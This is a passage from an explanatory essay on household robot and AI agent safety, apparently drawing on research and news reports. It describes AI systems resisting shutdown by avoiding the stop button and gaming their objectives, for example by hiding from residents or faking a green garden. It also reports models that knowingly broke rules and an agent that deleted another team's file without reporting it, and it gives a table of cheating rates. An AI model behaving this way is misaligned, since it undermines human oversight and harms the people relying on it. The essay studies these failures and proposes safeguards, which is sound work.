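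Even then, the faulty robot will avoid places where people can press the button if it can reach its goal another way. Carey considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing anything useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would lose by shutting down, the outcome depends on whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse or slightly better off.

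Earlier theorems had shown that deferring to people is worthwhile for a robot with correct beliefs about what they want. Carey points out that an off switch is there for when something in the robot is wrong, and the fault may lie in those beliefs. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* supports this concern, suggesting that even mild errors in a model of human behaviour can prevent any guarantee of accurate inference, and that real-world guarantees may be prohibitively difficult.

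In one proposal from Milli and colleagues, the robot checks its model by carrying out people's orders for a trial period and then testing whether the model predicts those orders accurately. This would catch a misunderstanding of the household's daily routine, but it could miss an error about something that didn't come up during the trial, such as what to do when a guest falls ill. Carey argues that a system which handles only some kinds of error will still resist correction in the others.

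The two positions are compatible in a home. A robot can use its uncertainty to decide what to do, while a small, separately tested circuit stops it whenever someone presses the stop button, regardless of what the robot has calculated. Residents would lose little if someone pressed the button by mistake. The circuit needs to stop the robot safely, however. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can be dangerous if it suddenly does nothing.

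### How the two errors mix

A robot that can influence the feedback it learns from can game its objective and misread the household at the same time. Suppose a manufacturer trains a robot to minimise complaints, and Ben complains about half the noise he hears while his grandmother never complains. The robot can improve its score by vacuuming outside her room while she naps instead of outside Ben's while he naps. If it also infers preferences from the complaint records, it will conclude that she doesn't mind the noise. Amodei and colleagues' fictional robot goes further and hides when people are around, so that they can't tell it about new messes.

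Penalizing questions has a similar effect, since a score such as PACT's can reward a robot for guessing. If residents rarely correct small mistakes, the robot's guesses will look good in its records.

The robot may also misread a room that it has rearranged. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.5 that the residents want the mugs on a low shelf, and puts them there because that shelf is easier for it to reach. A week later the mugs are still there. If the robot assumes that people arranged the room, it might put the probability of finding the mugs there at 0.9 if the residents prefer the low shelf and 0.3 if they don't, and raise its belief to 0.75. A second week would raise it to 0.9. But the residents may be too busy to move the mugs back. If they'd leave them there 95% of the time when they like the arrangement and 85% of the time when they don't, the belief should rise only to 0.53 after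 the first week.

Misreading a situation is a context-inference error. It becomes specification gaming if the robot also earns reward for satisfying the preferences it has inferred, because it can then make its work easier by changing the evidence about those preferences. Amodei and colleagues describe a comparable loop in advertising, where a system shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them even more popular.

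Fixing the reward function in advance is one remedy, but it stops the robot from learning anything new about the household. A better one is for the robot to record which changes it made and discount what follows from them. The manufacturer can also judge the robot on something it can't easily influence, such as an occasional visit by a person who looks under the rug. *Parenting* (2019) tested this kind of human judgement in a simulated garden where the agent was supposed to water dry plants but could make the whole garden look green by stepping into a bucket of water. An agent that counted green squares would be drawn to the bucket. One that learned from a person's preferences between short clips would not, since the person would never choose a clip of it standing there. This works only if the clips show the bucket, because someone who saw only the garden could be fooled as easily as the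 agent that counted green squares.

### Knowing a norm and breaking it

A robot can also understand the situation, recognise the norm and break it anyway. Suppose a resident has told the robot to stay out of the study, and its task is to dust every room. Its planner registers the instruction but still sends the robot in because the task covers every room. Explaining the norm again wouldn't help, because the robot already recognises it.

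AISI observed this in software. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. More often, models didn't mention in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating, so reading a robot's reasoning would catch only some violations. The models in *Robot Values* that recognised a value but didn't act on it may simply have been repeating their usual choice.

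Breaking a norm can be right, as when the robot enters the study because water is coming through the ceiling. It should then tell the resident what it did and why. For very important rules, it's safer not to rely on the planner. A door that stays locked to the robot, or a separate program that rejects any route through the study, keeps the robot out whether the planner misinterprets the rule or disregards it.

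The most recent figures on how often agents cheat come from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
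|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tests can't rank models with similar scores. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so a robot maker's choice of model could matter a lot.

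These are computer tasks, so a robot's rate of cheating at household chores could be higher or lower. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than specification gaming. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A household robot that cleared a shelf by throwing out a housemate's belongings would be doing much the same thing. Depending on what the robot knew about the owner, this could be a context-inference error, a side effect or a deliberate breach of a norm.

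User reports suggest that people complain more often about AI agents doing too much than about agents cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and used a language model to sort them, which labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody verified the reports, and they mostly concern software. The comparison probably also understates cheating, since people notice an agent that does too much more easily than one that has successfully faked its work. A resident would likewise see at once that a robot had reorganised the kitchen, but might take months to find dirt it had swept under the rug.
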